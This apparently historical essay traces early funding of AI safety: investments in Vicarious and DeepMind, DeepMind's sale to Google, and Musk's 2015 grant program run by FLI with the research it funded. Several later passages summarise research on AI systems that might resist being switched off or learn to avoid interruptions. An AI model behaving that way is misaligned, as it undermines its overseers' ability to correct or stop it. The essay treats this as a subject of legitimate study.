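Vicarious was founded in 2010, the same year as DeepMind, and also hoped to learn from the brain. OODA Loop, a security news site, quotes Vicarious's mission as "human-level intelligence in vision, language, and motor control".

Founders Fund was also an early investor in Vicarious. In August 2012 Vicarious raised $15 million in a round led by Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's funders Moskovitz and Tuna. Musk joined a $40 million round in March 2014, with Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and others. Each investor's return is hard to work out because the sizes of their stakes are not public.

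Musk's motive is better documented than the others'. CSER also described his investment in Vicarious as a way to monitor the risks of AI. Musk joined CSER's advisory board the same year.

Vicarious never came close to human-level AI. It turned to software for industrial robots, and in 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, bought it for about $100 million. Some of its researchers went to DeepMind. The stake was a poor way to monitor AI progress, because the advances that later alarmed people came from other companies. An investor who wants early warning has to guess which companies will succeed, and that was very hard in 2014.

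### Musk's bid and the sale to Google

Musk's investment may have helped Google find DeepMind. Both reviews of Mallaby's book say Musk boasted about his stake to Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Page later gave Hassabis's name to Alan Eustace, a Google executive who was assembling AI teams, and Eustace wrote to Hassabis out of the blue. Google would probably have noticed DeepMind soon anyway, since it was already spending heavily on AI researchers. But Musk, who had bought the stake because he was worried about AI, seems to have used it to advertise the company to Google, the buyer he later most objected to.

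Hassabis was ready to listen because he was tired of raising money, and nearly missing payroll had frightened him. Page argued that Hassabis could either spend his career building a company like Google or use Google's resources to build AGI. Founders Fund therefore probably influenced DeepMind more by withholding $10 million than through its board seat.

Facebook was also interested in buying DeepMind. When Hassabis visited Zuckerberg at home, Zuckerberg called AI amazing but was just as excited when Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing. Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more. Metz and colleagues give a different reason for Facebook's failure, though both may have contributed. The founders had set two conditions for a sale: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would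 oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept the conditions.

Musk then tried to buy DeepMind, reportedly to safeguard it for humanity, but Hassabis turned him down. Mallaby argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that this was because Musk had no serious computing power at the time, while Google had a great deal. *Book review* adds that Musk might have struggled to raise enough money without Thiel's support, although OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent AI company could raise enough.

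Musk's 3 percent stake in DeepMind got him a hearing but was not enough for him to acquire the company. Google bought all the shares, so every outside investor lost whatever access ownership had given them. Metz and colleagues write that Musk made a profit but was unhappy.

Founders Fund was in a much stronger position. Under UK law, shareholders with more than a quarter of the votes can block changes to a company's constitution, and the fund's 27 percent stake was enough to do so if its shares carried ordinary voting rights. But a DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the founders always had a majority on the board. Thiel also had little interest in using such power. He thought start-ups should succeed or fail on their own, and that an investor's job was to pick unusual ideas, not to coach the people behind them. His firm had not even got its way over the location of DeepMind's office.

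### The ethics board

The founders secured the most important safety measure to come out of the sale, the promise of an ethics board. Metz and colleagues do not credit the investors with any part in it. According to *Book review*, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for the board.

The board first met on August 14, 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a SpaceX conference room just outside Musk's office. Hassabis had invited Musk to join, partly to prevent hard feelings over the failed bid. Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn also attended, as did Page, who had quarrelled with Musk about the dangers of AI about a month earlier.

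Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting. By the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded as a rival. Mallaby writes that Hassabis believed they had used what they heard to "double-cross him". Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work on AGI in one careful team, without a race, but members of his own safety board had started a competitor.

This is largely Hassabis's account. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby 2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, though also on interviews with his critics and rivals. Musk probably did not get the idea from the meeting. He had been bitter about the bid since early 2014, and his dispute with Page had already convinced him that Google should not control the technology. What he learned at SpaceX may have added some urgency.

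The choice of members was a mistake in any case. A safety board needs to hear a company's confidential plans, and Hassabis had given a seat to Musk, who had recently tried to buy the company and was angry that he had failed. The seat also put Musk in a weaker position than his shares had, because shareholders have legal rights, while members of an advisory body have only what the owner agrees to give them.

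The founders obtained both of their conditions in 2014, but neither lasted. The Millicosm *Book Review* calls the plan for oversight "a complete failure". By August 2026 there was no oversight committee, Google had fully absorbed DeepMind, and the company was selling military technology to the government. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive that month.

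### Whether the investments sped up AI

Critics of these investments argue that people who feared AI helped bring it about sooner, because their worries did not change what the companies' engineers did with the money. Their case is strongest for DeepMind's 2010 funding. The Singularity Institute ran the Summit, its main researcher made the introduction, and its best-known donor supplied most of the money. Mallaby writes of that time that "there was no other capital available". Four years later Google owned DeepMind and was soon putting close to $1 billion a year into its research. If safety researchers needed as much time as possible, as the Institute believed, the investment worked against them.

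One reply is that DeepMind would have found the money elsewhere, which is more convincing for 2013 than for 2010. In 2010 the founders had a few small investors like Gammon, and without Thiel they would probably have had to wait or start with a much smaller team. By 2013 Hassabis was able to replace the missing $10 million at short notice, and two of the world's richest technology companies wanted to buy DeepMind.

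A reasonable guess is that Thiel's money brought DeepMind forward by about two years. Its effect on AI as a whole was smaller. Hinton's group made its breakthrough in Toronto without money from any of these donors, and that result led Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu to bid against one another. Some company would have built a large AI laboratory in the 2010s even if Hassabis had never met Thiel. But its founders might not have worried about safety, and it might not have provoked Musk into starting a competitor.

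Another reply is that somebody was going to own these companies, so it was better for the owners to care about safety. Suleyman made a similar argument about the founders' own work, saying the goal was to reduce the technology's harms, not to stop or pause it. The sale gives this some support, because the founders turned down a larger payout from Facebook to keep their conditions.

But that is evidence for having careful founders, who would have held the same views with other shareholders. The argument is harder to make for the investors. Founders Fund had real power but didn't want to use it this way. Musk and Tallinn were worried but held only about 4 percent of the shares between them, and neither could have stopped the sale or made Google keep its promises. They also invested when DeepMind had other options, so their money probably did little to speed it up.

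## Elon Musk's 2015 gift and how its grants were awarded

A year after Google bought DeepMind, Musk and Tallinn funded an attempt to draw university researchers into AI safety. Tallinn paid for a conference, and Musk pledged $10 million for research grants. FLI, which organized both, was eight months old. Musk's pledge was about 450 times the $22,410 that FLI spent in 2014, according to the tax data ProPublica collects under *Future of Life Institute*.

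### Puerto Rico and the open letter

FLI held the conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in Puerto Rico in early January 2015, with some help from CSER. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended three days of talks, which Tallinn alone paid for. FLI spent about $145,000 on conferences that year, mainly on this one. CSER (2015) reported that Musk attended.

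The conference led to a paper on research priorities and an open letter supporting it. The signatories argued that AI had become successful enough for researchers to study how to make it "robust and beneficial", and that useful work could begin immediately. FLI used "robust" to mean that people could count on the benefits because AI systems would do what people wanted. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft among the signatories. The letter had more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year.

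Signing the letter committed people to little. In the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018), Tegmark, FLI's president, conceded that the letter "merely spoke in vague terms" about keeping AI beneficial. He contrasted it with principles from FLI's 2017 conference, which mention superintelligence and existential risk by name. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures in 2015, because a company's head of research could sign without accepting Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's argument. The signatures are therefore good evidence that leading researchers had come to see safety as a respectable subject, but weak evidence that they feared extinction.

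FLI announced Musk's pledge on January 15. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduced the announcement, in which Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He said that he agreed with them and was therefore committing the money. Their views can't fully explain the pledge, since he had been warning about AI in public for months. But in June 2014 he had told interviewers that he did not know what anyone could do about the danger. The letter and the priorities paper gave him research to fund and a list of respected scientists who wanted it done.

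### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the competition on January 22 and set a March 1 deadline for first applications, giving applicants less than six weeks (Kumar, 2016, *Grants Timeline*). FLI set aside about $6 million of Musk's money for this round and kept the rest for later ones, according to its overview of the request for proposals (*Grants RFP Overview*, 2015).

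FLI offered two kinds of grants. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 were for small groups working on one research question for up to three years. Center grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million were for setting up a research center on AI policy. Such a center would compare possible policies, from industry guidelines to mandatory rules, and forecast how AI would develop under each. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education.

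In computer science, FLI listed four kinds of problem:

- Verification: proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- Validity: making sure that a system that meets its specification does not also do something unwanted.
- Security: preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control: keeping people meaningfully in charge after the system starts to operate.

Reviewers were to judge whether a proposal was on topic and how much good it would do per dollar. Work that only made AI more capable was not eligible. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), Daniel Dewey, the FHI researcher who helped FLI run the competition, explained the distinction by comparing AI research to a nuclear power plant. One engineer may work on making the reactor more efficient, while a safety engineer makes sure it does not blow up. FLI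 gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable, including work on present-day problems that might be a first step.

FLI also wanted proposals that other funders would turn down. It wrote that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, and vice versa. Applicants didn't need academic credentials, but reviewers would consider their qualifications. Universities could keep at most 15 percent of a grant for overhead (buildings and administration).

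One risk was that professors would relabel research they were already doing as safety work. The Future of Life Institute's guide for applicants, *An International Request for Proposals*, called this "fishing for money" and promised that the institute would reject such proposals, or stop paying for any it had funded by mistake. The rule was hard to enforce, and Open Philanthropy's staff later wrote that they had become more concerned about nominal safety projects that continued work the researchers would have done anyway.

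### From 300 applications to 37 awards

About 300 researchers and groups applied, asking for $105 million in total. The first application consisted of a project summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. Outside experts in AI, law and economics, most of them professors and some from industry, read these applications. FLI counted 16 reviewers in all and kept their names confidential, as scientific funders usually do.

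Tegmark (2015) announced in *AI grant results* that by March 30 FLI had invited "roughly the strongest quarter" of applicants to submit full proposals. These applicants, about 75 in all, had until May 17 to write up to 15 pages, or 20 for a center. Experts reviewed the full proposals, and in late June a panel met to rank them and adjust budgets. FLI announced 37 awards on July 1, just over five months after the call.

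About 12 percent of applicants won a grant, including about half of those who reached the second stage. The grants covered only about 6 percent of the money requested.

| Type of grant | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | 71% |
| Policy center | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| All awards | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

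FLI puts the round at $7.1 million, about $400,000 more than the total of the awards it lists. It may have counted the money available, since Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 add up to $7.19 million.

The only center grant went to Bostrom at Oxford, for a center shared with Cambridge. The 32 project grants were small, averaging about $149,000. The largest was $342,727, and ten were below $100,000, the bottom of the range listed in the call. First applications had requested about $350,000 on average.

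FLI had deliberately pushed budgets down by predicting, in an email to the finalists, that projects of $250,000 would have a much higher success rate than projects of $500,000, and that projects of $100,000 would have a higher rate still. Open Philanthropy's staff later noticed that many three-year projects were getting about $60,000 a year, less than they would expect one graduate student to cost. At the size applicants first asked for, the same money would have paid for about 14 projects. Spreading it over 32 made more sense as a way to get many academics to take up the subject than as a way to solve hard problems.

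GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the long applications and small budgets might be part of the reason, though they had not been able to ask. They also thought the loss of these proposals might help explain why the awards included rather little work on deep learning, then the fastest-moving part of AI.

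### Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy had followed the competition since January 2015, with the idea of adding money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It named AI risk a priority in March, while FLI was reading the first applications. Howie Lempel, an Open Philanthropy program officer, went through these applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised the organization and later co-founded Anthropic.

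Open Philanthropy concluded that FLI would have to reject some promising proposals if it had only $6 million. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. Its representatives attended the panel's meeting in June and focused on the proposals that could be funded only with the extra money. They settled on $1,186,000 because that was enough to fund every proposal in the panel's strongest group.

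The terms of Musk's gift created a second problem. FLI had to spend $2 million of his money a year for three years. If the panel allocated the full $2 million for the first year and a quarter of it went to one-year projects, $500,000 would go unused in each of the next two years, and FLI could award only $5 million of the $6 million. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction and could pay for short projects. Lempel also helped revise about ten budgets to fit the three-year pattern, and many applicants accepted the change.

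Even so, some of Musk's money was probably left over. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's grant from the awards FLI listed leaves about $5.5 million for him to have funded, some $480,000 less than the $6 million.

In a review a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 winners had been "below the bar" when it decided to contribute. It withheld their names to protect their reputations. The estimate is plausible, since eight projects of average size would have cost almost exactly the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy gave. But its staff were not sure that all eight depended on the grant, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other projects' budgets.

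Amodei's place on the review panel may have mattered as much as the money. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage, and ten got through. Open Philanthropy believed that those ten would not have advanced without him. Four of them won grants.

The staff did not try to put a dollar value on what their grant achieved. They thought FLI was very unlikely to have found the money for the extra projects elsewhere, since Musk was the only other donor to the round and had fixed his limit from the start. They thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found another funder, but this did not worry them much because they cared about the competition as a whole. It was the first to openly invite mainstream academics to work on AI safety, and they feared that good researchers who were turned down might lose interest in the subject.

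They were later more modest about that benefit. The competition would have gone ahead without them, so they judged that their money had probably added little to its wider effects. Lempel still thought their involvement had been worth the $1,186,000, but he was less sure it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it.

Open Philanthropy also had complaints about FLI. FLI had polled the reviewers to estimate how many initial applications were of high quality, but when Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than expected. They attributed this to FLI being both their partner in choosing good research and an organization asking them for money, which gave it a reason to make the proposals look good. Some applicants did not know which topics were eligible or whether they were supposed to negotiate the overhead limit with their universities.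 Open Philanthropy thought more planning and a less rushed schedule would have helped, but it called the panel strong and was pleased with its decisions.

### Who chose the recipients

Open Philanthropy's approval carries some weight because its staff saw the proposals and the panel's written reports, which outsiders could not. But the staff had conflicts of interest. They disclosed that one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and that five had worked for or been associated with FHI, where one of their analysts, Nick Beckstead, had worked. MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Dewey was a friend of Beckstead's and later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk.

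FLI had similar ties to the winners. The largest award went to Bostrom's center while Dewey, who worked at Bostrom's institute, was helping to run the competition. The two largest project grants went to Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Francesca Rossi of Padua, who both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. These ties don't show that the panel was unfair. Russell and Rossi were leading AI researchers who would have been strong candidates anywhere, and in 2015 it would have been hard to find qualified people in this field who did not know one another. But the reviews were confidential, so the public cannot check how the panel handled these cases.

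Thiel had picked the Singularity Institute himself and let it spend his money as it liked, while Musk chose the subject, the organization in charge and the rate of spending, and left the choice of recipients to reviewers. The grants formally came from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account at a public charity that pays out grants on someone's recommendation, in this case FLI's. For a professor this was an ordinary research grant, won in competition and paid to the university, and it was much easier to accept than money from an institute that hoped to build a friendly superintelligence. About 30 of the 37 awards went to people at universities or academic institutes. Rossi was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence at the time, and another winner, Thomas Dietterich, was president of the main association of AI researchers.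 MIRI's two grants came to $299,310, more than Thiel is known to have given it in any one year, and put its researchers on the same list as teams from Stanford and Harvard. Thiel's money had kept the Institute going for years without bringing it this kind of acceptance, which Musk's program could bring quickly partly because it funded people who already had standing.

### The second round in 2018

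FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whatever areas proved most promising. It opened a second round in December 2017. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) explained that many new groups and funders had entered the field but most of them worked on short-term problems. The new round was therefore only for research relevant to AGI.

This time 181 teams asked for $47 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019). FLI awarded $2 million to ten of them. The success rate was under 6 percent, less than half the 2015 rate, and the average grant rose to $200,000. Conn (2018) confirms in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that both rounds were part of Musk's original $10 million.

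### How much of the $10 million Musk paid

Musk's gift was a pledge, and FLI received or spent it over several years. The table compares FLI's tax returns with the amounts it spent on AI research. The research figures come from the shares of spending in FLI's annual reports for 2015, 2017 and 2018 and in its *2016 Annual Report* (2017).

| Year | Contributions from all donors | Total spending on tax return | Spent on AI research |
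|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.11 million | $1.70 million | $2.6 million |
| 2016 | $3.29 million | $2.71 million | $2.2 million |
| 2017 | $2.30 million | $1.95 million | $1.2 million |
| 2018 | $2.72 million | $2.99 million | $2.2 million |
| 2019 | $2.38 million | $1.28 million | — |
| 2020 | $0.48 million | $0.47 million | — |

FLI's annual report gives total spending of $2.9 million for 2015, about $1.2 million more than its tax return. The difference is almost exactly the size of Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant money probably went out through the donor-advised fund without being recorded in FLI's own accounts. From 2016 on, the two sets of figures roughly agree.

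FLI spent about $8.2 million on AI research from 2015 to 2018, or about $7 million without Open Philanthropy's contribution. The awards listed for the two rounds total $8.7 million, slightly more than FLI had spent, because some of the 2018 grants were still running. Musk's money would have covered about $7.5 million of that total, so about a quarter of his pledge did not go to either round.

Musk had probably paid the full $10 million by the end of 2019. His money was available at $2 million a year. Contributions to FLI were above $2 million in each year from 2015 to 2019 and then fell by four fifths, a pattern consistent with five payments of $2 million. FLI also ended 2019 with net assets of $2.35 million, close to the $2.5 million that the two rounds had not used. This is only an inference, because the totals do not identify donors and another large donor could have produced the same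 pattern. Musk could also have paid the money into the donor-advised fund earlier, with FLI receiving it in yearly amounts.

Musk gave to FLI at least once more. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reports that his foundation's tax filing for 2021 lists $4 million for FLI, out of about $160 million in gifts to nonprofits that year. Some of this may have been the rest of his 2015 pledge, if he had not finished paying it. By then he was a much less important donor to FLI, which took in $670 million in contributions in 2021, the year of a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In March 2023, Reuters corrected its story *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* to call the Musk Foundation a major donor to FLI instead of its primary donor.

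The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now refuses donations from any company trying to build AGI, and its *Finances* page gives Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples.

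## What the 2015 grants produced

The 37 awards of July 2015 ranged from $20,000, for Kaj Sotala's study of how machines might learn human concepts, to $1.5 million, for a policy center at Oxford and Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute published each winner's name, project title and award amount but did not sort the projects by subject. The table groups them by the main question in each project's title and summary, although several would fit in more than one row.

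| Subject | Awards | Total | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy center | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Making machine learning reliable, secure and explainable | 7 | $1,259,581 | 19% |
| Learning what people want | 5 | $739,689 | 11% |
| Building ethical rules into machines | 3 | $675,000 | 10% |
| Keeping advanced AI stable and under control | 4 | $595,050 | 9% |
| Economics and finance | 3 | $476,318 | 7% |
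| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |
| Formal verification | 3 | $337,563 | 5% |
| Forecasting and strategy | 4 | $293,930 | 4% |
| Law and research ethics | 2 | $241,974 | 4% |
| Autonomous weapons | 1 | $136,918 | 2% |

Computer science received about 54 percent of the money, close to the half that FLI had planned. Education and conferences together received 7 percent, although FLI had expected to spend about 15 percent on education alone.

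Of the 32 research projects, the 13 that received $200,000 or more got 63 percent of the money, and the ten that received less than $100,000 got 13 percent. By a rough count, only eight projects were mainly about AI that matches or surpasses people. They received $875,730, or 18 percent of the project money. Most of the others dealt with problems that AI systems already had in 2015, such as giving confident answers in situations unlike any in their training.

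### Learning what people want

The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell. He wanted to know how a machine could pursue the right goal when people cannot write that goal down. Researchers already had a method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and works out which goal would explain the actions. The method assumes that the person acts as if alone and makes no effort to teach the machine.

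In his proposal, Russell promised "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of this method. His student Dylan Hadfield-Menell published it with him and two colleagues in 2016 as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their game, a person and a robot earn the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a range of possible goals and narrows them down by observing what the person does.

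An example from the paper, restated in dollars, shows why this matters. Suppose a person values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49 cents. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A person acting alone would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total value of $46.92. Making one of each is worth two cents less at first, but it lets the robot infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, which brings the total to $51.

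The team then studied when such a robot would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) argued that a robot unsure of its goal has a reason to allow this, because the person's decision gives it information about the goal. Ryan Carey showed the same year that the argument can fail if the robot starts with a wrong model of what people value. A robot that has ruled out the true goal may become confident in a false one and have no reason to defer.

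The Future of Life Institute credits the 2016 paper to Russell's grant. The paper matches his grant proposal, which supports this but also means that he had the central idea before he had the money. The grant probably let his group develop the idea faster, but he would likely have pursued it anyway.

Owain Evans of FHI received $227,212 to work on a related problem. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people choose well, so a machine that observed someone putting off a visit to the doctor might infer that the person did not care about health. Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built models of people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation, and used them to infer preferences from choices. In one example, a person heading for a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The model can interpret this as a lapse by someone who would rather have eaten at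 the café. Human subjects who were shown such cases explained them in similar ways.

This works only if the programmer has already described the right kinds of error. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a machine cannot tell a person's preferences from their mistakes by behavior alone, even if it favors the simplest explanation. Someone has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Evans's method was therefore useful for known biases, but it could not on its own answer his proposal's larger question of whether a machine could learn all of human values by watching people.

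### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI received $250,000 under the name of its researcher Benja Fallenstein. It proposed to study simplified mathematical models of powerful AI, especially "corrigible" agents, which do not resist when programmers try to correct their goals. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* compares the plan to early work on rocket equations, done decades before anyone could build a space rocket.

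The best-known result was a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It later helped MIRI win a larger grant from Open Philanthropy. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues treated the probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on statements. They proved that an algorithm can set prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly could win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the algorithm learns to give sensible probabilities to many statements well before anyone could prove or disprove them.

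The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. FLI nevertheless predicted in its 2016 report that the work could revolutionize economics and game theory. There is little sign of that ten years later, though the result still interests people who study the theory of reasoning.

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" was closer to a safety measure. An ordinary optimizer picks the action with the highest score, which may be an extreme one its designers never considered. A quantilizer starts from a set of actions that a person might take, ranks them, and picks at random from the top fraction, *q*. If *q* is one tenth, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if the machine copied the person. A smaller *q* improves performance but weakens the guarantee.

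FLI lists no MIRI paper on corrigible agents, the proposal's main example, but does list a forum post by Taylor. Armstrong at FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote the closest paper, with funding for the Oxford center.

The grant came to about $83,000 a year, no more than 5 percent of MIRI's revenue in 2015 or 2016. MIRI would almost certainly have done most of this work without it.

### Tracing errors to training data

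Percy Liang of Stanford, who came from outside the existing safety organizations, received $255,160 to build machine-learning systems that detect when they are likely to fail. The most widely used result that the Future of Life Institute lists for his grant is a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Liang on influence functions, a technique from statistics.

Koh and Liang wanted to know which training examples had led a system to a particular answer. The direct way is to remove one example, train the system again and see what changes, but repeating this for thousands of examples is impractical. They instead estimated the change from the trained system, without retraining it. With these estimates they could find mislabeled examples and design small changes to the training data that made a system fail.

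Other researchers later found that the estimates can be unreliable for large neural networks. In 2023, a team led by Anthropic adapted the technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and used it to study which training texts influenced the models' answers. Koh and Liang were studying ordinary image classifiers and spam filters, but safety researchers could later apply their method to much more capable systems, which makes it an example of what FLI meant by near-term work that might be a first step.

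### Two small grants with large sequels

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive and what might follow, received one of the smallest grants. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI, enough for a part-time researcher until September 2016. She proposed to compare the computing power of the brain with that of supercomputers and to search the history of technology for sudden jumps in progress.

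Her most influential work was a 2016 survey, conducted with Evans and three colleagues, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the respondents' combined forecast of a 50 percent chance that within 45 years (by about 2061) machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when the team asked about the automation of every occupation, the 50 percent date was 122 years away. The two questions are nearly the same, so the answers depended heavily on the wording.

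Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The date for all tasks had moved up to 2047, but the date for all occupations was 2116. Some predictions in the first survey had already proved too cautious. Respondents had expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do so by 2023.

The Future of Humanity Institute counted the 2017 paper as its own and reported that it ranked 16th on Altmetric's list of that year's most discussed academic papers in any field. The paper is not on FLI's publication lists for 2016 and 2017. The grant probably still helped, since it supported AI Impacts during the year of the survey and another FLI grant supported Evans. If even a small part of the $49,310 went towards the survey, the grant was very good value.

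Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, received $50,000 for "Counterfactual Human Oversight". A machine that asks a person before every decision is safer but slow and expensive. Christiano proposed a machine that would predict what the person would decide instead of asking each time. He noted that the machine might predict wrongly, and that the person might not understand the decision well enough to judge it.

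FLI lists no paper from this grant. But in 2017 Christiano joined OpenAI, where he and colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method built on a similar idea. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the machine did better. The researchers trained a model to predict these choices, then used its predictions to train the machine to do what people preferred. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it too, so it has had much more practical influence than Russell's game.

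Little of this is due to FLI's money. Christiano was already writing about the idea before the award, and OpenAI and DeepMind had the staff and computers for the experiments. The problem he had named in his proposal also remained, because people cannot reliably choose the better of two answers they do not understand.

### The Oxford and Cambridge center

FHI and CSER were to share the $1.5 million for a Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) predicted that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI. The applicants argued that governments had usually made policy for dangerous technologies, such as nuclear fission, only after the technologies existed. They wanted to develop policies for advanced AI beforehand, since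 safety measures might take decades to put in place.

The money helped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) expand. Its *Annual Review 2016* reports that the institute grew by a third that year. The center also held two workshops, one on controlling AI and the other on policies for developing it responsibly. At the second, participants formed "red teams" to look for weaknesses in their own research plans and then in global security.

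In his main paper from this period, Bostrom argued that sharing AI research freely would probably do good in the short run, but could make the race to build advanced AI closer. The leading developer would then have less time to work on safety before others caught up. The question was practical because OpenAI had opened a few months earlier with a promise to share its work.

Armstrong and Orseau's paper was about switching machines off. If a person keeps interrupting a robot that learns from rewards, the robot may learn to avoid the interruptions because they reduce its reward. They proved that one common learning method already avoids this problem in the long run, and that a small change fixes another method. Their result does not cover a machine that understands what the switch is for and plans around it. FLI valued the paper partly because a DeepMind researcher had co-written it and the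 press had covered it.

The call for proposals had asked for a center that would compare specific policies and forecast the effects of each. FLI's reports describe more general work, in which Bostrom tried to set out what any good policy for advanced AI would have to achieve. The center's name seems to have fallen out of use within a few years, but FHI continued to work on AI policy. It set up a program on AI governance co-directed by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and in 2018 FLI awarded Dafoe $276,000 from Musk's money. The program left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, so it survived when the university closed FHI in 2024.

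### FLI's count of papers and events

FLI credited its grantees with 43 papers and 87 workshops by the end of 2016, and with another 33 papers and 118 events in 2017. These figures overstate what the grants produced. At least three papers, including Russell's, appear in the lists for both years. FLI described the first 43 papers as peer-reviewed, but the list of 43 on its program page includes working papers and a technical report from 2013, two years before the awards. The 2017 list has 43 entries, although FLI counted 33, and no journal or conference had yet accepted five of them.

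The event counts are even less informative. The program page lists 19 talks by Russell in less than a year, at places such as Davos and CERN. He was one of the best-known AI researchers in the world and would have been invited to give many of these talks without a grant.

Twelve of the 32 research projects have no paper under their leader's name in either year's list. They received $960,848, a fifth of the project money. Nine of the ten projects that got less than $100,000 have no such paper, compared with three of the 22 larger projects. This is not surprising, because grants this small often paid for part of one person's time.

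The lists miss some results, as Grace's survey shows. They include no paper by Heather Roff, who received $136,918 to study human control of weapons, but she co-wrote a briefing for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in April 2016. Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne co-wrote papers that FLI lists under another grantee. FLI's reports from these two years show no results for some other projects, such as Sotala's study of concepts and Seth Herd's study of brain-like motivation.

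### Open Philanthropy's review

The only detailed outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a year and a half after the projects began. It was not fully independent, because Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the round and FLI's staff read the assessment before publication. Open Philanthropy's staff also had not examined the projects in depth and had little confidence in their individual judgments.

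Their impressions were mixed:

- Four projects seemed especially likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition.
- Six policy and strategy projects probably would not have interested Open Philanthropy, and some of them might have happened anyway.
- Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work regardless.
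- Two grants, for training in reasoning skills, seemed likely to be valuable.

These groups cover at most 29 of the 37 awards, so at least eight drew no comment. Only the nine in the second group, about a quarter of all the awards, clearly funded worthwhile work that depended on the money. That is a respectable result for the first competition in a new field, where the reviewers had little past work to compare the proposals with.

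Open Philanthropy also looked at the first-year reports of the eight projects that would not have been funded without its contribution. Six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The weakest funded projects were therefore not obviously a waste of money, and a somewhat larger budget might have been well spent.

Most of the projects ran for more than a year. Because of the way FLI received its money, it paid for each of these as a series of one-year grants. This made it harder for grantees to plan, hire people and get their universities' approval.

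### Who entered the field and who stayed

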